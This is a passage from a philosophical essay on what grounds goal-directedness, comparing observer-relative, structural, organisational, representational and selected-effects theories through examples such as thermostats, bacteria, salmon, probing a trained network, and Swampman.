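The table shows that adopting one of these theories isn't enough to end the regress. That isn't a failure, since none of them was presented as a way to end it. The entries under "Observer" are simplified. Armstrong and Mindermann, for example, think that people need normative assumptions to infer what someone wants, but there could still be a fact about what that person wants.

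Kenton and colleagues come closest to explaining goals without relying on other goals. They define a terminal edge entirely in terms of changes and responses, so their test can show that a mouse wants cheese without mentioning anyone else's goal. A theorist could decide that having a goal is just showing this pattern of responses, and treat the pattern's origin as an ordinary question of biology. But then the frozen robot has no goal of charging its battery, and the thermostat doesn't aim at 20 degrees. To keep those ascriptions, the theorist must explain them by something other than the present ability to adapt.

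### The observer's answer

Most rows of the table that don't assume a goal leave a choice to the observer, and some theorists think they should. McGregor and colleagues regard a description in terms of goals as an optional perspective on a system, not an inherent property of it. If they are right, the regress never starts, because nothing had to give the thermostat a goal. It has one only in the sense that somebody finds it convenient to describe it that way.

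Rajcic and Søgaard also appeal to the observer when they deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They start from Dennett's view that several intentional descriptions of a system can be equally good if each predicts well in its own context. They argue that, in that case, a score can't measure a goal inside the system, and researchers should treat it as one more observation. In their view, taking the score to reveal an underlying goal brings back the idea of an essence, which Dennett's approach was supposed to avoid.

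Dennett doesn't draw this conclusion. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every detail. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular stripes with 10% of the dots flipped at random, we can describe the stripes in a few words and then list the exceptions, which take about 420 bits with the most efficient code. With 25% flipped, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so describing the stripes still saves space. With 50% flipped, it saves nothing, and there is no longer a pattern.

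Anyone may ignore the stripes, but whether the stripes shorten the description doesn't depend on who is looking. Goals can work the same way. If we know that a thermostat aims at 20 degrees and have the temperature record, we can reconstruct a winter of switch positions by noting only the hours when it went wrong. Dennett accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same data and both be right, though this doesn't make every description correct.

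Experiments reduce the observer's freedom further. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can design environments and test the agent in them. This also requires that the observer see everything relevant, and that the agent pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments. Real systems seldom meet these requirements, and optimality is again a normative assumption. But where they roughly hold, two observers who start with different guesses should end up agreeing.

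Rajcic and Søgaard's proposal for future research also fits poorly with their thesis. They recommend putting AI systems into realistic simulations and watching for persistence, sensitivity to norms and causal intervention, without ascribing intentions to anything. They describe goal-directedness as a phenomenon that comes before its use in explanation. If that is right, an observer can discover goal-directedness, even if no single score captures it.

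The interpreter regress is a more basic objection, because observers have goals too. McGregor and colleagues describe a theorist studying a robot that someone else built, perhaps for a purpose she doesn't know. They say her goal is to find out whether the robot can be interpreted as an agent, but their mathematics represents only the robot's goal. If the theorist has a goal only because a second theorist ascribes one to her, we can replace "conferred" with "ascribed" in the rule above, and the same proof works. With finitely many theorists and no circles of ascription, nobody has a goal. If two theorists interpret each other, the rule allows both to have goals or neither, as it does for A and B.

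The best reply is that an ascription can be correct without anyone making it, because whether a policy is optimal for a given teleo-environment is a mathematical fact. This stops the regress, but the observer's answer then rests on facts that involve no goals. Every policy is also optimal for some teleo-environment, so to exclude stones we have to prefer some ascriptions to others. Abel and colleagues suggest, following Dennett, that we might choose the frame that predicts or explains best. But a heating engineer and a parent explaining a candle to a child want different predictions about the same thermostat. If the right ascription depends on what they want, the explanation includes their goals again.

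One can avoid this by making every ascription relative to a stated frame. "The thermostat aims at 20 degrees, given these variables, this period and this standard of simplicity" is true or false regardless of who asks. The engineer's goals explain why she chose that frame, but they don't make the claim true within it, so the observer's answer doesn't depend on a further observer. Without a stated frame, however, the question of whether the thermostat aims at 20 degrees has no answer.

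Changing how we describe the frozen robot's behaviour also doesn't change its cause. The robot presses the left button because that button charged its battery during training. Someone who wants it to press the right one will have to retrain it or rewire the buttons.

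## Grounding the goal in the system's present structure

Suppose a storm throws scrap together in a shed and, by luck, produces a working thermostat connected to a heater. Nobody built it for a purpose, but it keeps the shed at about 20 degrees. If a system's goal depends only on its present structure, this thermostat has the same goal as one from a factory, and we can identify that goal without knowing where the thermostat came from.

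Grounding a system's goals in its present structure is appealing because we can examine that structure and apparently describe it without mentioning anyone's goals. Theorists disagree about which part of the structure matters. Some point to how the system responds to disturbances, others to how its parts keep one another in existence, and others to internal states that represent a goal.

### Reaching the same state despite disturbances

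In the 1940s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, began to ask what a homing missile has in common with a falcon chasing its prey. Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel developed this work into what Nagel called the system-property theory. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains its two central ideas:

- **Plasticity:** the system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
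- **Persistence:** when something disturbs the system, within a certain range, it makes changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A falcon's hunting is plastic because the falcon heads for its prey from anywhere in the field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey moves.

Nagel's full definition, as Tugby presents it in the book *Teleology* (2024), works as follows:

1. Choose a state G that is distinctive of the system, such as a body temperature of about 37 degrees.
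2. List the parts that affect whether the system is in G, with a variable for the state of each.
3. Look for primary variations. These are changes in one variable that would take the system out of G if the other variables stayed the same.
4. The system is directed towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other variables change in a way that keeps the system in G or brings it back.

Suppose a woman at rest produces 100 watts of heat, and loses 80 through her skin and 20 by sweating. Her temperature is steady because the gains and losses are equal. She then runs upstairs and produces 400 watts. If nothing else changed, she would gain 300 watts more than she lost and soon overheat. But the blood vessels in her skin widen and she sweats more, until she loses 150 watts through her skin and 250 by sweating. The rise in heat production was a primary variation, and the other two variables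 compensated for it.

For Nagel, being directed towards a goal comes in degrees, depending on the range of primary variations for which the system can compensate. We can calculate this range for the thermostat in the first section, where the room's temperature T changes each hour by a(W − T) + bB. If the boiler stays on, the room settles at the temperature where it loses heat as fast as it gains it:

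T = W + b/a

With a = 0.1 and b = 3, the boiler can keep the room up to 30 degrees warmer than outdoors, so the thermostat can hold the room near 20 degrees when the outside temperature is between −10 and 20. A boiler twice as powerful would extend that range down to −40, and a cooling unit with its own control would extend it above 20.

The theory doesn't depend on a system's history. A system that came about by accident can have the right organisation, and a system can be organised for something its designer never intended. Tugby cites an example from Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, in which a weapon is organised to kill innocent people although its designer didn't want this. On this theory, the body aims at 37 degrees because its parts compensate for departures from that temperature. Evolution explains how the parts came to do this, but having the goal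 consists only in their doing it. The chain of explanation therefore ends at physical facts that involve no goals, and these facts are a base in the sense of the previous section.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever we release it, and rolls back if we push it away. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say it is trying to reach the bottom. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out the same problem for pendulums and a vast number of other systems that return to equilibrium.

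One could accept that all of these systems have goals, but Nagel thought the concept would then apply to nearly everything and become superfluous. Bedau adds that faulty systems would have the wrong goals. For example, if a jammed thermostat held a room at 9 degrees, its goal would be to keep the room at that temperature.

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the system's variables to be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. It isn't clear which variables he meant. Bedau considers six versions of the requirement and argues that none works.

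| Requirement | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the local temperature meets it |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces are coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood don't meet it, because each responds only to the water |
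| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces | Most systems with real goals don't meet it, because their corrections have to match the disturbances |
| They are independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about | The marble meets it, because the bowl's shape brings about the balance |
| The causal link between disturbance and correction isn't simple and direct | One can make a pendulum's workings as roundabout as one likes without giving it a goal |

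Nagel defended the fifth version with the example of a governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. If someone disconnects the governor, its position no longer depends on the engine's speed, so the balance came from how the parts were connected and not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, because nothing pushes it back to where it was if someone shatters the bowl.

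His examples don't test whether it matters if the energy for the correction comes from the disturbance or from a separate supply. When we push the marble up the side of the bowl, the push stores the energy that brings it back. When a cold night cools a room, the energy that warms it again comes from the boiler's fuel, and the cold only operates a switch. Requiring a separate supply of energy, controlled by the departure from G, would exclude the marble and the pendulums in the table. But it would also admit some processes that don't seem to have goals, such as the weathering of rock, which speeds up in a warm climate and removes carbon dioxide from the air, so the atmosphere retains less of the sun's heat.

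*Teleology* raises the possibility that the marble has a goal to a lesser degree than a missile does, because the marble can compensate for fewer disturbances. This fits Nagel's view that goal-directedness comes in degrees, but it ranks some systems in the wrong order. Relative to the disturbances each is likely to meet, a marble in a very deep bowl can recover from larger ones than a thermostat with a feeble boiler can.

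Bedau concludes that the marble's behaviour is of no value to anyone or anything, and that no amount of complexity could provide that value. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble moves exactly as before, but its movements now contribute to the animal's goal of staying upright. Bedau argues that belonging to a more complicated system does not make the difference, because a solar system is complicated too, and a marble in a bowl somewhere inside it would still have no goal.

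This seems right about the marble, but it grounds goals in more than the system's present structure. The value of the steam engine's governor is its value to the people who use the engine, so the governor's goal depends on their interests as well as its own structure. If nobody uses the shed, the accidental thermostat has no goal. To ground goals in present structure alone, a theorist would need to find interests in that structure too.

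### When the goal is out of reach

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem in 1963. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out, so we can't identify the cat's goal from the outcome it reaches. If we drop the requirement that the cat reach its goal, too many goals fit. It might be waiting for a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream.

What the cat would do if a mouse appeared doesn't always match its present goal, as Tugby shows. Suppose that the owner would bring out some salmon at the very moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would then not catch a mouse if one appeared, although it is waiting for one now. We could stipulate that the cat's psychology stays the same for long enough to finish the hunt. But on this test, a bird of prey that systematically wounds its victims without killing them would still seem to aim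 at wounding them, even if it wants to kill them.

We could also stipulate that there are no obstacles, but we can't list every possible obstacle. If we define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome, we are left with the trivial claim that the cat will catch the mouse unless something stops it. A less demanding version, adapted from work on dispositions such as fragility, requires only that the cat catch the mouse in a suitable proportion of cases. This handles the salmon case, as long as owners seldom behave this way, but not the case of a bird that misses every time.

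Even a correct account of what the cat would do if a mouse appeared wouldn't rule out the cream, because the cat would go for cream too. A better question, following the method of Kenton and colleagues, is what would make the cat stop waiting at this hole. If the mice moved to another wall, a cat that learned of this would wait there instead. If the owner stopped serving cream, the cat would still wait at the hole. Its waiting therefore responds to the mice, not the cream. This reply works only for animals and machines that can learn, so it doesn't help with a thermostat.

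Tugby prefers to treat goal-directedness as a power, a real property of a system that is directed at an outcome whether or not the outcome ever occurs. A cat can be directed at mice that never come, just as a wire can be live even if nobody touches it. What the cat would do follows from its power but doesn't define it. This view avoids the counterexamples because it doesn't try to reduce the goal to anything else. But if nothing further explains the power's direction, the explanation ends at a primitive, which gives us no rule for ascribing goals in new cases.

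### Parts that keep one another going

A bacterium would fall apart if it stopped doing what it does, whereas the marble would still exist if it never returned to the bottom of the bowl. Supporters of the organisational approach argue that this difference gives living things goals of their own. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), Barandiaran and Rama defend a version of this approach that draws on the idea of closure of constraints, developed by Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio.

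A constraint is something that channels a process without being used up by it in the period we are considering. A pipe channels water, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction and is still there afterwards. Over longer periods constraints wear out, so something has to replace or repair them. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on another in the set and also helps to produce or maintain another in the set.

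In a much simplified bacterium, three constraints are enough to form a closed set.

| Constraint | What it does | What it depends on | What it helps to produce or maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Keeps the cell's contents together | Enzymes, which make its fats | Ribosomes, which would drift apart without it |
| Ribosomes | Assemble proteins | The membrane | Enzymes, which are proteins |
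| Enzymes | Speed up particular reactions | Ribosomes | The membrane |

Closure in a cell concerns only the structures that channel the flow of matter and energy. The cell still takes in sugar and gives off heat and waste, and it would stop working without a supply of energy.

Supporters derive norms from closure in roughly four steps:

1. The bacterium persists only while its parts keep replacing one another.
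2. This requires each part to contribute in a particular way and at a particular rate.
3. Whether a part does so is a fact about the cell, whoever is watching.
4. A part that fails to do so is malfunctioning, and behaviour that deprives the parts of what they require is a mistake.

Barandiaran and Rama give the example of the heart, which ought to pump blood at a certain rate because the liver, lungs and other organs depend on it to maintain themselves. The same reasoning applies to behaviour. If a bacterium swims towards a useless chemical that its sensors can't distinguish from sugar, it makes a mistake, because the chemical doesn't help maintain the bacterium's parts. The system-property theory had trouble with such mistakes, since a cell that reliably reaches the useless chemical looks just like one whose goal is to reach it.

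The last step is the weak one, because the first three show what must happen for the bacterium to persist, but not that it ought to persist. Bedau compares a plant with the vortex in a draining bath. Both need a continual supply of water, but water is good only for the plant, because only the plant has interests. Barandiaran and Rama point out that living things, unlike simple vortices, make their own components and the boundary around them. This real difference gives us a clear rule for excluding the vortex, but someone who doubts that a simple loop creates interests can reasonably ask why a more elaborate loop does.

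A theorist could instead drop the appeal to interests and use "malfunction" to mean "failure to do what the system's persistence depends on". The norm would then be entirely factual, and the theorist would give up the claim that anything is good or bad for the bacterium.

### Does the loop end the regress?

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) notes that Immanuel Kant is often thought to have explained the purposiveness of living things in this way, by saying that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others. This sounds like the circle of goals in the previous section, which was equally consistent with all of its members having goals and with none of them having any.

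The bacterium's loop is different because its parts don't confer goals on one another. The ribosomes make enzymes and the enzymes make the membrane's fats, all of which we can describe as chemistry. The loop is a fact about production and belongs to the base, and the goal of self-maintenance is supposed to follow from it.

Like the circle of the two window-cleaning robots, this loop becomes a chain if we date its steps. Yesterday's ribosomes made today's enzymes, and the chain leads back through the parent cell to the origin of life, which explains how the loop began but not what keeps it going now. The robots could have copied either goal equally well, but the bacterium's parts can keep replacing one another only in some arrangements, so their present organisation limits what the cell could be maintaining.

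### What a system must do to count as pursuing a goal

A system that maintains itself can still make movements that aren't goal-directed. Barandiaran and Rama begin with the popular idea that a goal is an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to move, as the marble moves to the bottom of the bowl. If a goal were only an attractor, no system could ever fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal, and the ultimate goal of every animal would be to die.

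They therefore require goal-directed behaviour to have a certain structure from beginning to end.

- **Initiation.** The behaviour has to take shape in relation to the goal. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note while out walking wasn't walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
- **Adjustment along the way.** The system compensates for small disturbances and can switch to another method if something blocks the first. These are close to Nagel's persistence and plasticity.
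- **Ending.** If the system succeeds, it moves on to something else. If it fails, it tries again, tries something different, or gives up in a way that affects what it does next. A broken washing machine that repeats the same cycle for ever doesn't meet this condition.

How a behaviour ends matters most for distinguishing Barandiaran and Rama's view from the system-property theory. They describe a party guest who wants ginger ale. He looks in the fridge and the pantry, then tries a shop, and finds some in a café. Each time he fails, he tries another means to the same end, and if every means failed, he would have to look for another way to satisfy whatever the drink was for. A robot might also stop once it had fetched a drink, but they argue that if it was only following instructions, success and failure would make no difference to it.

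They apply their account to a well-known mistake that infants make between 8 and 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A at least three times, and each time the infant finds it. The experimenter then hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. Older infants make the mistake only after longer delays, about five seconds at 10 months compared with three at 8 months. Infants also do much better if they stand up for the trials at B instead of sitting.

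Barandiaran and Rama interpret this as poor coordination between a means and an end, in which the infant wants the toy but reaches for A out of a habit that no longer serves this goal. The effect of standing up fits their interpretation, since a change of posture could plausibly disrupt the habit without changing what the infant wants. But they assume that the infant wants the toy and not just to repeat the movement. Their own conditions suggest a way to test this. An infant who wants the toy should react differently to an empty hiding place than to a full one, for example by searching elsewhere.

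The conditions refer to the goal at every stage, so they can help us check a proposed goal but can't ground it. Self-maintenance has to provide the grounding. In the proposed hierarchy, every goal is a means to a higher one except the maintenance of the whole organisation.

### Goals that don't serve survival

Many goals don't help anyone survive. The guest could quench his thirst with water instead of ginger ale, and a hunger striker's goal threatens his life. Barandiaran and Rama reply that habits maintain themselves as bodies do, because each repetition makes the next one easier. A person's habits also support one another, much as a bacterium's parts do. The ginger ale matters to the guest because it is connected with comfort, nostalgia and his sense of who he is. Similarly, one could say that the hunger striker preserves his identity as a campaigner, even though doing so harms his body.

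This makes the theory more plausible for people, but also easier to fit to any behaviour. Whatever someone persistently does, we can describe an identity that the behaviour maintains. To avoid this, the theorist has to specify the network of habits in advance and show that it would weaken without the behaviour. Some goals still seem to fail this test, such as a person's wish to abandon an entire way of life, including the habits that led to the wish.

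Pacific salmon raise a different difficulty for theories based on self-maintenance. They swim upriver, spawn and die, and spawning maintains neither their bodies nor any network of habits. *Teleology* discusses the philosopher Christopher Boorse's view that an organism's ultimate goals include reproduction as well as survival. That view covers the salmon, but a theory based on self-maintenance can't simply add reproduction as a goal, because the offspring don't maintain their parent.

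Nahas argues that theories of this type concentrate on how purpose is physically realised and give goals too small a role in explanation. He proposes instead that agents pursue a way of life, in which many activities fit together over the whole life cycle. Spawning fits this description easily. But the account he builds on treats agency as something we can simply observe, so it doesn't ground goals in facts that don't already involve goals. An account based on self-maintenance does, but it has to leave out the salmon's goal or explain it in another way.

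### States that represent a goal

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks that attempts to define goals by a system's observable behaviour have failed. They can't exclude the marble, identify a unique goal, or explain how a salmon can be heading for a stream that has dried up. He thinks it is more promising to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. On this view, the salmon can be heading for the stream because something inside it still represents the stream.

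A thermostat's goal could be grounded in the position of its dial, which represents a temperature that the mechanism compares with the sensor's reading. If we turn the dial from 20 to 17 degrees, the room settles at about 17. The goal is thus a state inside the system that we can find and change, so we can easily test whether it affects the system's behavior.

Being able to change the outcome isn't enough, though. We can also change where the marble comes to rest by denting the bowl, but the bowl's shape doesn't represent a goal. Unlike the thermostat, the bowl has nothing that registers the present state, here the marble's position, and compares it with what it should be.

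Experimenters usually have to change an animal's goal indirectly. Okasha describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes that food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat keeps pressing, the behaviour is a habit. If it stops, the pressing depended on the rat's wanting the food. This test changes the goal while the lever works as before, so it complements the test in which an experimenter moves a mouse's cheese without changing the mouse's goal.

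Dickinson also requires that if the food comes to depend on a different action, the rat can learn this. He argues that rats meet both conditions. Okasha thinks the second condition is too strict, because an animal could act on a desire without being able to work out what causes what.

Behaviour can also suggest inner states that aren't there. Hunting *Portia* spiders take detours that put their prey out of sight, and they seem to study the route before setting off. But experiments show that a spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its view. Anyone who inferred from the detour that the spider had planned it would be wrong about how the spider works, even if they predicted its path correctly.

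### Changing a goal inside a trained network

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to test whether an organism or AI system only appears to have a goal or has mechanisms that store and stabilise information about one. Artificial networks are convenient to test this way because an experimenter can read and overwrite their internal activity directly.

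Suppose that a trained network steers a simulated mouse to cheese in mazes that also contain a bell. An experimenter could look for its goal in stages:

1. She trains a probe, a simple program that tries to read the cheese's location from the network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the network contains this information, but may not use it.
2. She overwrites the activity with the pattern that normally occurs when the cheese is in another corner. If the mouse heads for that corner, the network uses the information.
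3. She looks for a different state that she can change to make the mouse go to the bell, while the network still registers correctly where both objects are.

Only the last stage would locate a goal. At the second stage, the experimenter has changed something more like a belief, and the mouse is still looking for cheese where it expects to find it. Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how easy it is to confuse a belief with a goal.

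After the change, the mouse should also pass Nagel's tests by reaching the bell from many starting points and finding another route when a wall blocks the first. The experimenter should compare her change with random changes of the same size, because a mouse that is merely confused will sometimes wander to the bell. If the mouse reached the bell first in 5 mazes out of 100 without any change, in 12 after random changes and in 85 after the targeted one, confusion alone would be a poor explanation.

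A negative result would be harder to interpret. The network may have no separate state for its goal, because its tendency to approach cheese is spread across all the connections that turn what it sees into movement. We could count all these connections as a representation of the goal, but then every policy would represent a goal, including that of a machine that always turns left. If we don't count them, a network could find cheese in every maze we gave it and still have no goal. Okasha faces a similar choice with development. A tadpole reliably becomes a frog, but it is controversial whether anything in its genes represents the frog. He thinks that if the processes people call goal-directed share no inner mechanism, we should conclude that they don't form a natural kind.

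### What settles the content of the inner state?

Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees too low, so the thermostat keeps the room at 22 when the dial is set to 20. If the dial's position represents whatever temperature it produces, it represents 22, the thermostat is working perfectly, and no thermostat could ever be badly calibrated. If the position represents 20, the thermostat is badly calibrated, and something other than the position's present effect must make it represent 20. The number printed on the dial can't do this alone, because it means 20 degrees only to people who read it that way.

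An intervention can't settle the question either, because turning the dial down by three degrees makes the room three degrees cooler on both interpretations. Looking for an inner part that reads the dial would only start the homunculus regress.

For a living body, self-maintenance might provide the answer. If the brain's control of temperature drifted and held the body at 41 degrees, we could call this an error because the other organs can't survive at that temperature. A thermostat's parts work equally well in a room at 20 or 22, so self-maintenance gives no reason to call either temperature an error. If the factory thermostat held the room at 22 with its dial set to 20, we would naturally call that an error because its makers meant the room to match the dial. The thermostat that the storm threw together has no makers, and if it kept the shed at 22, nothing in its structure would show that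 it had missed 20.

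## Grounding the goal in the system's history

Like the accidental thermostat, a heart has no maker, yet a cardiologist who calls a quivering heart faulty seems to state a fact. The historical view uses the past to explain why a heart can be faulty and that thermostat can't. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, whereas nothing that earlier thermostats did explains why the storm left this one in the shed. On this view, a part or disposition is for whatever effect explains why it persisted or multiplied, and a system's goals derive from what its parts and dispositions are for.

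### Why is it there?

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the modern version of this idea in *Functions* (1973). He proposed that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The heart is there because it pumps blood, and the pumping is a consequence of its being there. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but that isn't why it is there. Wright treated goals in much the same way. An animal does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about and occurs because of that tendency.

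Boorse replied with a case in which a scientist uses a hose to connect a laser to a supply of chlorine gas. He notices a break in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the break, so both of Wright's conditions hold. But nobody would say that the break is for releasing gas.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan traces Wright's trouble to the word "because". As Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out, Wright denied that "because it does Z" means "because things like it did Z in the past". She objects that he never explains how a truth about what X does now could cause X to be there now. Her own definition uses ordinary causal history. Roughly, a thing has what she calls a proper function in one of two ways:

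- **By copying.** It is a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and it exists because they did.
- **By production.** Something that already has the function made it, and normally performs that function by making things of this kind. Millikan calls such functions derived.

The break in the hose has no function, because it isn't a copy of earlier breaks that released gas, and nothing whose function is to release gas made it.

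In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander defends a similar theory, on which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. She and Millikan disagree about how far such a theory is an analysis of the concept of function. William Harvey discovered what the heart does in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection, so he can't have meant "selected effect" by "function". Millikan answers that she isn't analysing what anyone means. She is defining function in the way chemists define water as H₂O, and people recognised water long before they knew that definition. Neander thinks that defending the theory still involves some conceptual analysis.

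### The conditions, worked on the heart

Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, sets out what etiological theories require. He counts a trait as hereditary if offspring inherit it, and as contributing to fitness if it helps its bearers survive or reproduce.

| Condition | Pumping blood | Making a noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The trait is hereditary | Yes | Yes |
| 2. In the animal's ancestors, the trait contributed to fitness by having this effect | Yes, because blood carries oxygen | No |
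| 3. The trait varied among ancestors in a common environment | Yes, since some hearts pumped better than others | Yes, since some were louder |
| 4. Some ancestors were fitter than others because their version of the trait had this effect | Yes | No |

Buller distinguishes a weak theory, which requires only the first two conditions, from a strong theory, which requires all four. The third condition requires a common environment so that we compare the traits themselves. Someone who lifts a chair has not shown more strength than someone who fails to lift an identical chair bolted to the floor.

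Comparing how many offspring animals leave can't show whether a heart's pumping or its noise helped them, because a heart that beats harder may also be louder. Buller discusses the same problem with polar bears. The bears with warm coats are also the bears with heavy coats, so warmth and weight go with the same number of cubs. We have to ask which property helped. A lighter coat that kept the bear just as warm would have served it at least as well, while a heavy coat that let the heat out would not. Similarly, a silent heart that pumped would have kept an animal alive, while a loud one that didn't pump would not. These are questions about interventions, so the historical view needs a causal model of the past, just as the tests for agency needed a causal model of the present system.

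The second condition also excludes some effects that spread without helping the organism. Some fruit flies carry a gene that disrupts sperm lacking a copy of it, so 95 to 99% of a carrier's working sperm contain the gene. Males with two copies are sterile or die young. Disrupting sperm explains why the gene survives, but biologists don't call that its function.

Buller prefers the weak theory. If every ancestor had the same enzyme, selection never had an alternative to act against, so the enzyme has no function under the strong theory, however badly the animal needs it. Such cases may be common, since field studies have found selection on many features of body shape but on hardly any biochemical ones, probably because biochemical traits vary less. The strong theory better explains why animals have one trait and not another, but it can't assign functions to traits that never had an alternative.

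### How a part can fail at its job

A theory that bases function on history allows for malfunction. A heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, so a diseased heart can keep a function that it can no longer perform. A trait can even have a function that it usually fails to perform. Millikan observes that the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. The function of these displays is still to attract mates if the occasional success of earlier displays explains why animals perform them today.

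The history also helps with a problem for theories of present structure. To say what a cat at a mousehole would do if nothing stopped it, we had to list the possible obstacles or assume "normal conditions". Millikan asks what those are for a mouse called Amos, who tends to run away from cats. Amos won't run if he is under water, short of oxygen or heated to 1,000 degrees. If normal conditions are the average conditions for mice, then sending every other mouse into outer space would change what is normal for Amos. If they are the conditions in which he would do best, they include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that we need something like the conditions in which running away helped earlier mice survive.

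In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) says that calling functions normative means only that a thing can have a function it is unable to perform, and has nothing to do with values. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that self-maintenance gives a bacterium interests, but it means the theory doesn't settle whether anything is good for the animal.

### Does evolution bring goals back in?

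Differential copying explains the heart as it explained thick fur in a cold climate, through rates of reproduction and without mentioning anyone's goals. If 1% of a population has a version of the heart that pumps better, and animals with it leave 5% more offspring, each generation multiplies the odds that an animal has it by 1.05. After 200 generations, the odds have risen from 1:99 to about 175:1, so more than 99% of the population has the better heart.

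Millikan's definition properly ends the regress. It has the same form as the repaired rule in the section on where formalisms stop, with copying as the base and production as the step that passes functions on. The base comes with a test that we can apply to new cases, which a bare list of starting points lacks.

But biologists often speak of evolution as a designer, and one could suspect that the appeal to selected effects relies partly on this language. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a version of this worry. A breeder can select dogs for their speed and not for the long legs that come with it, because the breeder has speed in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so what could make it true that it selected polar bears for warmth and not for weight? If only an intention could, selected effects would depend on goals after all. The polar bear example suggests that no intention is needed,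 because the facts about which property kept the bears alive would be the same if nobody had ever thought about them. Where two properties contributed equally, there is no further fact about which one selection favoured.

Some histories of selection involve goals, as when peahens choose mates or people breed pigeons. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, describes how Goblot, a French philosopher, held early in the twentieth century that functions are selected effects, and counted both natural selection and intelligent design as selection. On this broad definition, the history behind a function sometimes leads back to a mind. Garson insists that functions must not consist in anyone's goals or interests, because otherwise philosophers couldn't use them to explain minds without arguing in a circle. He allows that mental states may be part of a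 selection process and help cause a trait to spread, but the trait then has its function because of that history, not because of what anyone now thinks of it.

Natural selection roughly passes Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent that values offspring, so someone who accepts this result can call selection goal-directed in that sense. The historical view doesn't depend on this description. By its standard, natural selection has no goal, because it isn't a copy of earlier selection processes that persisted by producing well-adapted animals.

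### From functions to goals

A function isn't always a goal. Okasha notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. Only behaviour, processes and whole organisms seem to have goals, so the historical view needs a criterion for which functions count as goals.

Even for behaviour, goal and function can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, since they respond to artificial lamps in the same way, and that the function of the movement is to secure oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that the goal and function differ. Selection favoured the plankton's response to light because of a benefit that came with it.

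One could say that the plankton's real goal is to avoid predators and that they use light as a cue, or that their only goal is steady light. The first answer helps explain why plankton behave this way at all, while the second predicts what they will do in a tank with a lamp and no fish.

Millikan claims that conscious human intentions have proper functions that match their content. The function of a wish to be warm, for example, is to bring about warmth. Even a wish that nobody has had before, such as a wish to visit a newly built museum, can have such a function, because the function can derive from the evolutionary history of the mechanisms that form such wishes.

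### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. But it has no history of selection or learning, so on the historical view its heart isn't for pumping and it has no goal when it reaches for the door.

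Many people take this as a refutation. Swampman would do whatever Davidson would have done, and we could predict its behaviour by ascribing the same desires to it. Every theory that relies on present structure ascribes the same goals to both.

Millikan discusses an accidental double of this kind and accepts the conclusion. She compares the double to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know how to use the word "gold". In the actual world, nothing remotely as complicated as a person has ever come about without a history of selection. A complicated structure is therefore excellent evidence of a function, but it isn't what gives something a function, just as turning litmus paper red is evidence that something is an acid but isn't what makes it one. She adds that nothing in the double could be defective, since no norm applies to it.

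Her reply works if the aim is to find out what biologists are tracking when they ascribe functions. It is less convincing for goals, which people use to predict behaviour as well as to explain where it came from. Someone who denied that Swampman was looking for its keys would be worse at predicting what it did next. The case also shows how little the past can add to the causes acting now. Davidson's history explains why he has the dispositions that take him home, but once he has them, they would take him home whatever their history.

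Accidental doubles are easier to imagine for software than for people. An engineer's copy of a trained network's file can still meet Millikan's condition on copying. But if a random-number generator happened to produce the same file, the resulting program would have no functions on her view, even though no experiment could distinguish the two programs.

### What the frog is after

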